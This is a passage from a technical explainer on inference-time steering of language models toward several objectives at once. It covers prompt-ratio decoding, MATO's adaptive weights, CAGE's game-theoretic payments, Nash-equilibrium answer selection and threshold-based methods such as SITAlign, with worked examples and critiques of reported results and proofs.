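Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, instead compare two opposite prompts for each objective, an *expert prompt* that encourages the quality and an *adversarial prompt* that discourages it. To write these prompts, the software collects several answers to a question and scores them with a reward model. It shows a language model the best half as examples for producing even better answers, and the worst half for producing even worse ones. This process repeats, and after about three rounds the pool of answers stops changing much. A strong language model then looks at the questions with the widest range of scores and writes one prompt that would lead to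 answers like the best ones and another that would lead to answers like the worst.

During generation, write p_i⁺ and p_i⁻ for a token's probability under the expert and adversarial prompts for objective i. The new probability of the token is proportional to

w₁ · (p₁⁺ / p₁⁻) + … + w_k · (p_k⁺ / p_k⁻)

A rare token can have a very high ratio even if it makes no sense in context. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the expert prompt is more than a tenth of the most likely token's.

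The method is worse at finding compromises because it adds the ratios, whereas MOD multiplies probabilities. At equal weights, a token with a ratio of 10 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness scores 5.05 and beats a token with a ratio of 2 for both.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B and scored the answers with reward models. Steering Phi-2 toward one objective at a time on the helpful and harmless conversations raised helpfulness from 1.43 to 1.76 and harmlessness from −0.53 to −0.20. But on a second dataset, Llama-2-7B's harmlessness stayed at about −0.55. With two objectives, changing the weights produced a well-spread set of trade-offs from a single untuned model. Replacing the constructed prompts with a stock sentence containing one keyword, such as "harmlessness", made the trade-offs worse, as did dropping the adversarial prompts.

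This method needs a reward model for each objective to construct the prompts, but not during generation. It therefore can't immediately handle an objective that a user has just typed.

REAR can, because it requires only the preference text. It scores an answer y to a prompt x, given a preference text c, as

log p₀(y | x) + λ · [log p₀(y | x, c) − log p₀(y | x)]

This λ differs from RMOD's. At λ = 1, the score is the answer's log-probability with the preference in the prompt. *REAR* uses λ = 20 by default, which strongly amplifies the preference. Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −50 without the preference and −48 with it, while another has −46 and −47. At λ = 1, the second answer scores higher, −47 to −48. At λ = 20, the first scores higher, −10 to −66, because adding the preference to the prompt made only the first answer more likely.

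The software can use this score to choose among 16 complete answers, or to run a tree search that extends partial answers line by line and keeps the best branches. On the test of stated preferences, choosing among 16 answers raised the test score from 67.0 to 74.1, and tree search raised it to 77.7. After five intervening exchanges, tree search scored 33.4, compared with 13.3 for ordinary generation. On a test with detailed, individual preferences, the two methods added only 1.0 and 1.5 points to a base of 75.3.

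REAR balances a preference against the question. In its experiments, raising λ steadily improved the preference score and steadily lowered helpfulness. If the preference text contains several objectives, λ amplifies them all together, so it can't favour the neglected one.

A further test checked whether the score depends on the meaning of the preference text. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy was 82.6% when the text called for the rigour of a mathematician, 74.8% when it called for creative fiction, and 74.6% with ordinary generation and no preference text. *REAR* concludes that the gain comes from a real match between the preference and the task. However, the model also had the preference text in its prompt when it wrote the 16 candidates, so some of the gain may come from better candidates rather than better selection.

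### How MATO sets the weights

MATO keeps a separate score for each objective and changes the weights as the answer grows. Let c_k be the instruction for objective k, such as "use concise language", and let t be the text written so far. The score is

S_k = β · [log p₀(t | x, c_k) − log p₀(t | x)]

The software computes this token by token and adds up the results. If u_k is the weight the user gave to objective k, the new weight is

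w_k = u_k · exp(−S_k / τ) / (u₁ · exp(−S₁ / τ) + … + u_K · exp(−S_K / τ))

A high score therefore lowers an objective's weight, and a low score raises it. *MATO* derives the formula by choosing the weights that minimise

w₁S₁ + … + w_K S_K + τ · KL(w ‖ u)

Without the last term, the KL term, all the weight would go to the lowest-scoring objective, as in the max-min game behind RMOD. The KL term penalizes moving away from the user's weights, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution has the same form as the basic steering rule, but with a minus sign because objectives with lower scores now get more weight. It is exact, so the software doesn't need RMOD's repeated adjustments.

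Suppose the user weights helpfulness and conciseness equally, and their scores so far are 2 and 0. At τ = 1, the factor is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for helpfulness and 1 for conciseness, so the new weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. At τ = 4, they would be 0.38 and 0.62. If the user had asked for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the new weights at τ = 1 would be 0.35 and 0.65, and the software would steer more strongly toward conciseness even though the user gave helpfulness more weight.

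Small differences in per-token probability can change the weights a lot. Subtracting one score from another cancels the frozen model's unprompted probability, so with β = 1, a lead of 2 means that the text is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely under the helpfulness prompt as under the conciseness prompt. Over 100 tokens, an average difference of 2% per token is enough to produce this lead.

The user's weights also give an objective a head start in the formula, but they don't fix its share for the whole answer. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for conciseness, helpfulness keeps the larger weight until its running score leads by log 4 ≈ 1.39, after which conciseness has the larger weight. That threshold is the same for 50 tokens or 5,000, so the user's weights can matter a great deal in a short answer, but the running scores will probably matter more in a long one.

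### From weights to tokens

MATO next combines several versions of the frozen model's next-token distribution, one for each objective's prompt. It raises each to the power of that objective's weight and multiplies them, as MOD does with tuned models. It also multiplies by the distribution from a prompt that lists all the objectives with the user's original weights:

q(token) ∝ p₀(token | all objectives) · p₀(token | c₁)^w₁ · … · p₀(token | c_K)^w_K

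The combined prompt stays the same throughout the answer. It keeps the text coherent and gives the user's priorities an influence that doesn't fade.

The last stage refines q in 80 small steps. Each step raises tokens whose current probability is higher than in the unprompted model, with one penalty for moving away from q and another for moving far from the previous step. Every step only adds and rescales log-probabilities, so the whole sequence reduces to one formula. With the settings in *MATO*, the result after 80 steps is proportional to

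q · (q / p₀)^0.93

Here p₀ is the unprompted distribution. If only two tokens are possible and the prompts raise the probability of one from 0.25 to 0.50, refinement raises it to about 0.74. Refinement amplifies whatever the prompts have already changed, without using the separate objectives again. A builder could replace the 80 steps with this single calculation.

In the formula for the final distribution, the combined prompt and the weighted product of the separate prompts each have an exponent of 1.93. Changing the weights affects only the weighted product, so the combined prompt, whose contents are fixed, still supplies much of the steering.

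### Four preferences at a time

The main test in *MATO* uses 945 requests, each with four equally weighted user preferences covering style, the reader's background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5 on each preference separately, using a rubric from the dataset. The table gives the average over all four preferences, followed by the average of each answer's lowest score.

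| Frozen model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.58 / 1.49 | 2.78 / 1.64 | 2.97 / 1.80 | 2.99 / 1.87 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.78 / 1.69 | 3.07 / 2.00 | 2.99 / 1.88 | 3.23 / 2.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.66 / 2.34 | 4.19 / 3.23 | 4.28 / 3.39 | 4.30 / 3.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.36 / 2.04 | 3.97 / 2.96 | 4.03 / 3.10 | 4.08 / 3.22 |

OPAD, an earlier method, puts all the preferences into one prompt and amplifies that prompt's effect on each token. It and three similar methods were designed for a single objective. Two of the four, CoS and Amulet, had lower worst scores than plain prompting with nearly every model. With Llama-3.1-8B, Amulet's worst score was 2.07, compared with 2.96 for the prompt alone. Amplifying a combined prompt can therefore make results worse, perhaps because it also amplifies the model's errors in interpreting the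 trade-off.

MATO has the highest scores with all four models, but its lead is small. *MATO* highlights a lead of 0.37 over OPAD in the worst score with Llama-3.2-1B, but Linear Alignment scored 2.11 with that model, only 0.14 behind MATO. With the other three models, MATO leads the best alternative by 0.03 to 0.12. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the same comparison, the leads were between 0.04 and 0.07. Both judges rank MATO first, which is fairly convincing evidence that it is better, but few users would notice a difference of that size.

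Larger models gain most from the prompt. With Qwen3-32B, listing the preferences raised the worst score from 2.52 to 3.92, and MATO raised it to 4.12. With Qwen3-0.6B, the prompt added only 0.15 and MATO added a further 0.23.

MATO has a clearer advantage in general helpfulness, or how well the answers meet the original request, which GPT-4o rated separately from the preferences. With Llama-3.1-8B, MATO's answers scored 4.11 and the unprompted model's scored 4.08. OPAD's scored only 3.58, a drop that preference scores alone would not show.

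The preference scores also need some caution. One request asked for a sentence using the words "bench", "kid", "line", "ride" and "sit". The unprompted model wrote "The bench kid line ride sit", which is not a proper sentence, and scored 1 on three preferences and 3 on harmlessness. MATO's answer began with the same six words, then described children playing in a public space. It scored 4, 5, 3 and 4, although the opening still made no sense.

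### More objectives, and different weights

A separate test varied the number of preferences from 2 to 10. Average scores were:

| Preferences | In the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.31 | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 4.15 | 4.28 | 4.30 |
| 6 | 3.51 | 3.65 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 3.10 | 3.15 | 3.36 |
| 10 | 2.97 | 2.99 | 3.15 |

*MATO* describes its gains over OPAD as small for two to four preferences and clearer for six or more. All three methods get much worse as the number of preferences grows. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the software drew the preferences at random from a list that includes both "concise" and "verbose", and no method can satisfy both. The scores are averages over preferences, so they don't show whether MATO's gains came on the neglected ones.

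*MATO* tested whether users can choose the trade-off by varying the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 and scoring the answers with two reward models. Plain prompting and OPAD scored well, but their results didn't spread out evenly as the weights changed. This fits the findings of Labroo and colleagues, since both methods rely on the model to interpret weights written in a prompt. MATO's results covered the range much better. Three methods that train the model, including MOD, also gave smooth fronts but generally scored lower.

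In one example, MATO's response to a request for a story about nuclear physics changed with the weights. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, the story explained fission and fusion. With 0.7 on humour, it was about a scientist who tries to power a neighbourhood with breakfast cereal and uranium. A model trained by reinforcement learning for the humour-heavy weighting replied that it wasn't sure it should tell the story.

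### What reweighting adds

An ablation with Qwen3-0.6B, on a subset of the requests, separates the effects of reweighting and refinement on the worst score:

| | Changing weights | User's weights throughout |
|---|---|---|
| With refinement | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Without refinement | 1.83 | 1.62 |

Reweighting raises the worst score by only 0.07 on a scale of 1 to 5 in the full system, but by 0.21 when there is no refinement. Refinement adds 0.18 with fixed weights and only 0.04 with changing ones. The two overlap, so a builder who has implemented one can expect little from adding the other. With neither, the worst score is 1.62, about the same as the 1.64 this model achieved in the main test with all the preferences in one prompt. Using a separate prompt for each objective apparently brings no benefit until something amplifies or rebalances them.

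*MATO* also tested other ways of accumulating the scores on 100 requests. A plain sum keeps every early imbalance, so the weights may still be correcting for the first paragraph when the model is writing the last. A moving average gives each new token's score a weight of 0.05 and gradually discounts the old ones. Its worst score was 1.90 and its average score was 2.88, compared with 1.87 and 2.76 for the sum.

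One hundred requests are too few to tell whether the difference in worst scores is real. A moving average stays about as large as a single token's score, while a sum keeps growing. If two objectives differ by 0.3 on the moving average, equal weights at τ = 1 move only to 0.43 and 0.57. So if τ was still 1 in this test, much gentler reweighting did at least as well as the standard version. A builder might therefore start with the moving average, which also keeps the weights closer to what the user asked for.

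### Does the score measure satisfaction?

MATO's reweighting is useful only if a low score means that the answer neglects the objective, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Even if the prompted model were the ideal model for objective k, the true reward would be S_k + β log Z_k(x). MOD could ignore the second term because its weights are fixed, but MATO's reweighting compares scores across objectives, and the term differs between them. MATO leaves it out because it is unknown. *MATO* acknowledges in its appendix that such offsets can affect the comparison, and that the derivation doesn't show that the scores are accurate or on a common scale.

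This can send the weight to the wrong objective, because the score measures how much more likely the instruction makes the text, not how well the text follows the instruction. Suppose a user asks for a recipe and wants the answer to be both harmless and amusing. Nearly any recipe is harmless, so the instruction to be harmless hardly changes the model's probabilities, and its score stays around 0.1. The instruction to be amusing changes them much more, and its score reaches 5. At equal weights and τ = 1, more than 99% of the weight goes to harmlessness, which the answer already satisfies, and the model stops adding jokes.

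*MATO* tested the scores against ratings from two language-model judges, with no human raters. One measure was the AUROC, the chance that a higher-rated objective also gets a higher score than a lower-rated one. It was 0.71 to 0.73 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.76 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores are therefore informative, more so with the larger model, but they get the order wrong in at least a fifth of such comparisons. Rewording the text around each objective's description left the ranking of scores largely unchanged, with a consistency of 0.91 to 0.94. That test didn't reword the description itself, so it doesn't cover users who state the same preference in different words.

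A builder can check the scores before relying on them. For each objective, people pick some answers that satisfy it and some that don't, and the software computes S_k for both groups. If the two groups' scores overlap heavily, the frozen model doesn't respond to the instruction well enough for the score to control the weights. If the scores separate, but satisfactory answers score around 0 on one objective and 5 on another, the builder can subtract those typical values before reweighting. The recipe's harmlessness would then count as normal instead of neglected. The builder should compare answers of similar length, because S_k is a sum that grows with every token.

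## Letting each objective decide how hard to push

RMOD and MATO both use a central rule to move weight toward whichever objective is behind. CAGE (Common-Agency Games for Alignment), which Chen and colleagues proposed in May 2026, keeps the user's weights fixed. It calculates how strongly each objective should push for each possible token, given how strongly the other objectives are pushing. When an objective's favoured token is already likely, a stronger push would help that objective little, so CAGE reduces it and the other objectives have more influence.

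The idea comes from economics. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies situations in which several parties, called *principals*, independently try to influence one *agent*. For example, a broker may sell goods for several manufacturers, or a state and a federal government may tax the same firm. Each principal offers a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent responds to the total. In CAGE, the objectives are the principals, the frozen model is the agent, and the possible next tokens are the outcomes. The payments are numbers that raise the tokens' probabilities.

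### The game at each token

CAGE considers the frozen model's 50 most probable tokens at each position. The reward of token i for objective j comes from one of GenARM's reward models:

q_j(i) = log p_j(i) − log p₀(i)

Here p_j(i) is the reward model's probability for the token and p₀(i) is the frozen model's. If the objective has weight w_j, its payment y_j(i) must satisfy

0 ≤ y_j(i) ≤ w_j q_j(i)

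An objective's payment for a token must therefore be between zero and the token's weighted reward. Some log-ratios are negative, which would leave no permitted payment, so a builder has to make the rewards non-negative first. Adding the same constant to all of an objective's rewards does this without affecting the final payments. It is safer than replacing negative rewards with zero, which discards information about how bad the worst tokens are.

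Let Y(i) be the sum of all the payments for token i. The frozen model's response is then

p(i) ∝ p₀(i) · exp(Y(i) / τ)

This is the basic steering rule, with payments in place of rewards and τ in place of β. Each objective's *utility* is the average weighted reward it has left after paying:

U_j = the sum over tokens of p(i) · [w_j q_j(i) − y_j(i)]

The strength of each objective's push is subtracted from its weighted reward to give its utility. If every objective pushed with its full weighted reward, the response would be the same as steering by a weighted sum, and every utility would be zero. An objective that pushes less keeps some of its reward, but the tokens it favours become less likely.

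The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, where no objective can raise its utility by changing only its own payments. In each round, it computes each objective's best payments, holding the others' at their values from the previous round. It stops when the payments settle to within a tolerance of 0.0001. In the experiments, it then picks the most probable token and starts again at the next position.

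### How much an objective pays

A small increase in the payment for token i has two effects on an objective's utility. It costs more whenever the model picks that token, and it moves probability toward the token and away from the others. The rate at which the utility changes is

p(i) · ([w_j q_j(i) − y_j(i) − U_j] / τ − 1)

Setting this to zero gives the best payment:

y_j(i) = w_j q_j(i) − U_j − τ

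If the result is negative, the best payment is zero. An objective therefore pays only for tokens whose weighted reward exceeds its utility plus τ, and it pays exactly the excess. The upper limit on payments has no effect, because U_j can't be negative.

Suppose the frozen model gives tokens X and Y equal probability, and τ is 0.1. X has a weighted reward of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for conciseness, while Y has 0 for helpfulness and 0.6 for conciseness.

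| | Token X | Token Y |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward for helpfulness | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted reward for conciseness | 0 | 0.6 |
| Payment from helpfulness | 0.58 | 0 |
| Payment from conciseness | 0 | 0.47 |
| Probability with a weighted sum | 98% | 2% |
| Probability at equilibrium | 76% | 24% |

The weighted sum gives X a lead of 0.4, which becomes 4 after dividing by τ and gives X a probability of 98%. At equilibrium, helpfulness pays 0.42 less than its reward, and conciseness pays 0.13 less. Helpfulness would lose more by paying its full reward, because its token is likely to win anyway. Its utility is 0.32, compared with 0.03 for conciseness. Because helpfulness reduces its payment more, X's lead in payments is only about 0.12, and its probability is 76%.

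The software would still pick X, because it always takes the most probable token. When there are only two tokens and each objective pushes for a different one, the equilibrium always ranks them in the same order as the weighted sum. The less extreme probabilities would change the text only if the software sampled from them. The experiments didn't sample, so CAGE could choose a different token from the weighted sum only when an objective stopped pushing or when more than two tokens were involved.

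### Scale still matters

An objective contributes nothing if its weighted rewards vary by less than τ, because even its best token's reward isn't far enough above the average. Suppose the conciseness scorer used a scale one tenth as large, so that Y's weighted reward was 0.06. Conciseness would then contribute nothing, helpfulness would contribute about 0.20 for X, and X's probability would rise from 76% to 88%.

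Chen and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium preserves trade-offs better when objectives have different reward scales. That may be true while every objective is pushing, since the stronger one reduces its push more. But a scorer whose scores have a small enough spread has no influence, whereas in a weighted sum it would have a little. A builder therefore still needs to compare the scorers' spreads, as Karmakar and colleagues did for Swiss-Knife, and may need to normalise the scores.

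Adding objectives can disable them in the same way. The weights sum to one, so each weighted reward shrinks as the list grows, while τ stays the same. If an objective's best token has a reward 0.5 above that objective's average, then at τ = 0.1 the objective contributes only if its weight is above 0.2. Six such objectives with equal weights would each have a weight of one-sixth, so none would contribute and the frozen model would write without any steering. A builder can detect this by recording how often each objective contributes.

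### Tokens that serve both objectives

The equilibrium can also work against compromises. Suppose the frozen model gives three tokens equal probability and τ is again 0.1:

| Token | Weighted reward for helpfulness | Weighted reward for conciseness | Probability with a weighted sum | Probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 11% | 39% |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 11% | 39% |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 79% | 22% |

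Z, the compromise, has the highest combined reward. The weighted sum strongly favours it, but at equilibrium it is the least likely of the three.

Each objective's contribution falls short of its weighted reward by U_j + τ, which is about 0.26 here. This shortfall is subtracted once for X and Y, which each receive a contribution from only one objective, but twice for Z, which receives one from both. The total contribution is therefore 0.74 for X or Y and only 0.69 for Z. This is a free-rider problem, in which each objective contributes less to Z because it benefits from the other's contribution. Z would be the most likely token only if its reward for each objective were above 0.65.

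At equilibrium, each objective's average weighted reward is 0.52, below the 0.53 it would get without steering and the 0.58 it gets with the weighted sum. So CAGE reduces the stronger objective's advantage when two lopsided tokens compete, but it can make both objectives worse off when a good compromise is available.

The original economic model can avoid this problem because its principals can offer negative payments. Helpfulness could then penalise Y, and conciseness could penalise X. Bernheim and Whinston prove that if the agent is risk-neutral (it cares only about the average payment), the outcome the principals would choose by cooperating is also an equilibrium. The language model in CAGE responds like a risk-neutral agent whose cost of acting is the KL penalty, so the cooperative outcome is the ordinary weighted-sum distribution. CAGE can depart from that distribution because it does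 not allow negative payments.

Bernheim and Whinston do find a free-rider problem in some cases where the agent is risk-averse and must be paid to work harder. Each principal then weighs only its share of the gain against the full added cost. The frozen model has no risk aversion, so the free-riding in CAGE has a different cause. A version that allows penalties would be worth testing, but under this theorem it could lead back to the weighted sum.

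### What the theorems establish

Chen and colleagues prove several results about CAGE, but some of the proofs don't fit the game as they define it. Their Theorem 3 describes the equilibrium as the distribution p that maximises

the average of Q(i) under p − Jτ · KL(p ‖ p₀) − J · c(p)

Q(i) is the token's weighted sum of rewards, J is the number of objectives, and c(p) is the largest value of −τ log(p(i) / p₀(i)) over the tokens. The last term is there because payments can't be negative.

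In the example with X and Y, this formula gives each token 50%, whereas the payments gave 76% and 24%. An even split can't be an equilibrium here. Under the formula, it would involve no payments, leaving helpfulness with a utility of 0.5. X's reward of 1 is well above 0.5 + τ, so helpfulness would gain by paying for X.

The proof in the appendix has two faults. It relies on a lemma from Bernheim and Whinston in which each principal can cancel the others' payments before making its own offer. Cancelling requires negative payments, which CAGE forbids. The proof also drops a term, J − 1 times the average equilibrium payment, as constant. The payments in that term are fixed, but their average depends on p, which is being optimised. Restoring the term and allowing negative payments gives the weighted-sum distribution again.

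The proof that the equilibrium exists and is unique uses a different formula, which gives X a probability of 69%. An equilibrium still exists, because each objective has exactly one best set of payments, and this set changes continuously as the other objectives' payments change. These conditions allow a standard fixed-point theorem to be applied. The equilibrium is unique in both worked examples, but uniqueness still needs a general proof.

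Another theorem concerns stability. It states that small changes in the rewards or in the frozen model's probabilities cause only proportionally small changes in the equilibrium, provided that

τ > 2N²JR / [m(1 − (N − 1)m)]

N is the number of candidate tokens and m is a lower bound on their probabilities. R must be at least as large as any objective's vector of rewards after paying. Whenever an objective pays for a token, it has U_j + τ left on that token, so R is at least τ. The right-hand side is then far larger than τ, and the condition fails. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee stability in any case where an objective pays, though the equilibrium may well be stable in practice.

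The last result concerns *regret*, the extra utility an objective could have gained over all the solver's rounds by sticking to its best fixed payments. If the solver converges, the average regret per round falls to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the solver isn't guaranteed to converge. It does converge in the example with X and Y, where each round near the equilibrium reduces the error to about 43% of its previous value.

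These problems don't invalidate the experiments, because they use the solver and not the formulas. But a builder shouldn't replace the solver with the formula in Theorem 3, and should log any positions where the payments don't settle.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The main experiment used 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with Alpaca-7B as the frozen model and τ = 0.1. A second test used the same small reward models to steer Alpaca-65B. CAGE+ is a variant that uses PARM's single reward model instead of a separate one for each objective.

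| Frozen model | Method | HV | MIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| 7B | GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| 7B | PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 |
| 7B | CAGE+ | 176.60 | 0.667 |
| 7B | CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 |
| 65B | GenARM | 262.23 | 0.722 |
| 65B | PARM | 221.96 | 0.657 |
| 65B | CAGE | 356.32 | 0.828 |

CAGE has the highest scores with both frozen models. With the 7B model, its HV is 129% higher than MOD's and its MIP is 55% higher. Chen and colleagues report these gains as more than 200% and more than 150%, but those figures are CAGE's scores as percentages of MOD's. With the 65B model, the gains over GenARM are smaller, at 36% in HV and 15% in MIP.

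The comparison omits *UniARM*, which reported an HV of 129.16 on this task. It also ranks the three older methods in the opposite order from Lin and colleagues. The size of CAGE's lead is therefore uncertain.

It is also unclear how much of the lead comes from the game, because CAGE and GenARM also differ in the rewards they use and in how strongly they can steer. GenARM multiplies each reward model's log-probability by its weight. CAGE uses the log-ratio between the reward model and the frozen model, and dividing by τ = 0.1 can multiply this log-ratio by up to ten times the weight.

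Stronger steering, meaning a lower τ, does appear to cover more of the space. In a separate test with a coarser set of weights, HV was 219 at τ = 0.4, 240 at 0.3 and 271 at 0.2. At τ = 0.1, it was between 313 and 329, depending on whether the software considered 10, 20 or 100 tokens, so the number of candidates made little difference. The most useful comparison would be with a weighted sum of the same log-ratios, with τ tuned separately. A builder can run it by setting each payment to the full weighted reward and skipping the solver.

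Comparing CAGE+ with PARM comes closer to isolating the effect of the game, because both use the same trained reward model. CAGE+ has 72% higher HV and 33% higher MIP. But PARM sets the reward model to the user's weights and uses its log-probabilities directly, while CAGE+ puts all the weight on one objective at a time and uses the log-ratios as separate rewards, so the rewards and the strength again differ. CAGE+ also loses PARM's speed advantage, because it has to run the reward model once per objective for every token.

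CAGE+ scored well below CAGE, so the separately trained reward models worked better here, even though Lin and colleagues built PARM to avoid conflicts between separate models. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because the game handles such conflicts better than addition does, or because PARM's model gives less distinct rewards when it is set to one objective at a time.

Chen and colleagues call CAGE "training-free". CAGE itself adds no training, but it reuses GenARM's two reward models, which took 1.6 hours each to train. Adding an objective therefore requires training one more reward model, as it does with GenARM.

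### Three objectives

Adding humour as a third objective shrinks CAGE's advantage. Chen and colleagues steered LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with 1.1-billion-parameter reward models, using 200 prompts and 31 weight settings. CAGE's HV was 7.26, against 7.17 for GenARM, and its MIP was 0.723, against 0.684. The HV gain of about 1% is too small to matter much, especially with so few prompts.

The results vary more across pairs of objectives than the totals suggest. When only helpfulness and humour had weight, HV rose from 1.60 to 2.26 and MIP from 0.678 to 0.865. CAGE also beat GenARM on the pair of helpfulness and harmlessness. But when only harmlessness and humour had weight, HV fell from 1.81 to 1.53 and MIP from 0.907 to 0.810, mainly because CAGE reduced harmlessness.

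Chen and colleagues suggest that the frozen model was already quite harmless, so the game could add little. The payment rule could explain this more specifically. If the reward model and the frozen model largely agree about which tokens are harmless, the log-ratios vary little, and harmlessness may fall below the threshold and pay nothing while humour continues to pay. Recording the payments in this experiment would show whether that happened.

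CAGE improved MIP when all three objectives had weight, but the gains were concentrated in settings where helpfulness competed with one other objective. Chen and colleagues had expected the game to matter most with all three. The observed pattern also fits the payment rule, because splitting the weight three ways makes every weighted reward smaller relative to τ.

As the weights changed, CAGE's harmlessness and humour scores varied more widely than GenARM's. GenARM's harmlessness scores covered only 78% of the range that CAGE's did, and its humour scores covered 92%. The helpfulness ranges were almost identical.

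GenARM and CAGE can give different results even when all the weight is on one objective. In one printed example, about whether music classes for babies are useful, GenARM scored 3.08 for helpfulness and CAGE scored 2.84 when all the weight was on helpfulness. With all the weight on humour, both scored about 1.0 for humour, but CAGE had the better harmlessness score, −1.24 against −2.17. GenARM used emojis and joked about not being a music expert, while CAGE bantered about the music of different decades. This is only one prompt, but the game can't explain either difference because there was no trade-off to settle. The differences must come from the rewards or the strength of steering.

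### A game between answers

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) also looks for a Nash equilibrium, but its players are two ways of answering a prompt rather than objectives. Each player's goal is to produce the answer that people would prefer.

This addresses a weakness of reward scores, which always put answers in a single order even though a group's preferences may have no such order. Suppose one user ranks three answers P, Q, R, another ranks them Q, R, P, and a third ranks them R, P, Q. Two of the three users prefer P to Q, two prefer Q to R, and two prefer R to P, so whichever answer the software chooses, a majority would prefer a different one. The equilibrium is to choose each answer a third of the time.

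The main algorithm, Best-of-Nash, has the frozen model write several complete answers. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other in every pair. The algorithm uses these estimates to calculate a mixture of answers that no single answer in the sample is expected to beat more than half the time. A second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the mixture through repeated small updates, which is faster for large samples.

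Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms with 64 answers per prompt and 100 prompts from each of three datasets. Another language model compared the chosen answers with reference answers, and a draw counted as half a win:

| Method | TLDR (summaries) | HelpSteer2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 62.9% | 44.1% | 23.9% |
| Best-of-Nash | 73.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% |
| Nash Mirror Descent | 73.1% | 67.8% | 46.7% |

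These are large gains in overall preference, and on TLDR both algorithms matched a version of the model trained with DPO. But the gains don't show that the answers were better balanced. The preference model produces a single overall judgement, so the user has no weights to set, and the software can't detect whether helpfulness or conciseness is being sacrificed. The equilibrium can also be a mix of thorough answers and curt ones, rather than answers that are each balanced.

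## Setting a minimum for some objectives and maximising the rest

Some objectives may only need to be good enough rather than maximised. For example, if the answer to a medical question has to be safe and under 200 words, the best answer is the most helpful one that meets both limits.

*Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, separates objectives that people may trade flexibly from constraints that should remain non-negotiable. It proposes combining multi-objective reinforcement learning, which provides tools for the trade-offs, with safe reinforcement learning, which provides tools for the constraints. Training would produce reusable representations of both the trade-offs and the constraints, and the system would adapt to each user's preferences during generation. Some training methods already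 make this split. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives preference weights to one group of objectives and enforces the others as constraints.

A limit can also be easier to understand than a weight. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) asks what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply, whereas anyone can check whether a response meets a limit of "no more than 200 words". But someone has to choose the limit, and Son and colleagues point out that methods with user-specified constraints need this extra information, while their max-min weighting does not.

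### A floor for conciseness

In the four-answer example, a conciseness floor of 0.5 selects B, which no fixed weights can do. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) notes the same limit of weighted sums for non-convex trade-off surfaces in general. Raising the floor selects each answer in turn:

| Conciseness floor | Answer selected |
|---|---|
| 0.40 or lower | A |
| Above 0.40, up to 0.50 | B |
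| Above 0.50, up to 0.62 | C |
| Above 0.62, up to 0.95 | D |
| Above 0.95 | None |

The choice depends only on which answers meet the conciseness floor and how the scorer ranks their helpfulness. Dividing every conciseness score by ten therefore doesn't change the choice, as long as the builder divides the floor by ten too. With a weighted sum, the same rescaling nearly removed conciseness from the decision.

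However, the rule gives no credit for conciseness above the floor. An answer scoring (0.81, 0.50) would rank above one scoring (0.80, 0.95), although most people would prefer the second. A builder can correct this by giving conciseness a small weight when ranking the answers that pass.

### Why a multiplier is still a weight

Several methods apply the minimum to the average over many answers instead of to each one. Suppose such a method must maximise average helpfulness while keeping average conciseness at 0.5 or more. If β is small enough for the KL penalty to be negligible, the best solution gives A 82% of the time and D 18% of the time. Average helpfulness is then 0.83 and average conciseness is 0.50, which looks better than always giving B, but the 82% of answers that are A fall below the minimum.

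The usual way to find such a solution is to use a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ that is the weight given to the objective with a minimum. (It is unrelated to the λ in RMOD.) The software maximises helpfulness plus λ times conciseness, and adjusts λ until average conciseness meets its minimum. Here that happens at λ ≈ 1.18, where A and D tie and both score higher than B and C. Dividing the score by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum with weights of 0.46 and 0.54, the same weights at which A and D tied before.

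A multiplier is therefore a weight that the software calculates from the limit, so the builder doesn't have to set it. This method still can't select anything that a weighted sum can't, so it can't select B.

### SITAlign: a threshold at every token

SITAlign, introduced in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), maximises one primary objective while requiring the others to reach set thresholds. It is based on *satisficing*, an idea from Herbert Simon's work on human decisions that people often pursue their main goal and accept anything good enough on the rest.

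A preliminary experiment tested whether setting a minimum makes sense for harmlessness. Zephyr-7B-β, a small chat model, answered prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. A reward model scored the answers between −36 and 0, and GPT-4 classified each as harmful or harmless. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so raising scores much further would gain little. However, almost one in ten of the answers that meet a −12 threshold could still be harmful.

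Let Q₁(z) be the forecast of the primary reward if the next token is z, and let Q₂(z), Q₃(z) and so on be the forecasts for the other objectives, with thresholds t₂, t₃ and so on. At each position, SITAlign looks for the distribution p over next tokens that solves this problem:

maximise E_p[Q₁(z)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to E_p[Q_i(z)] ≥ t_i for each other objective i

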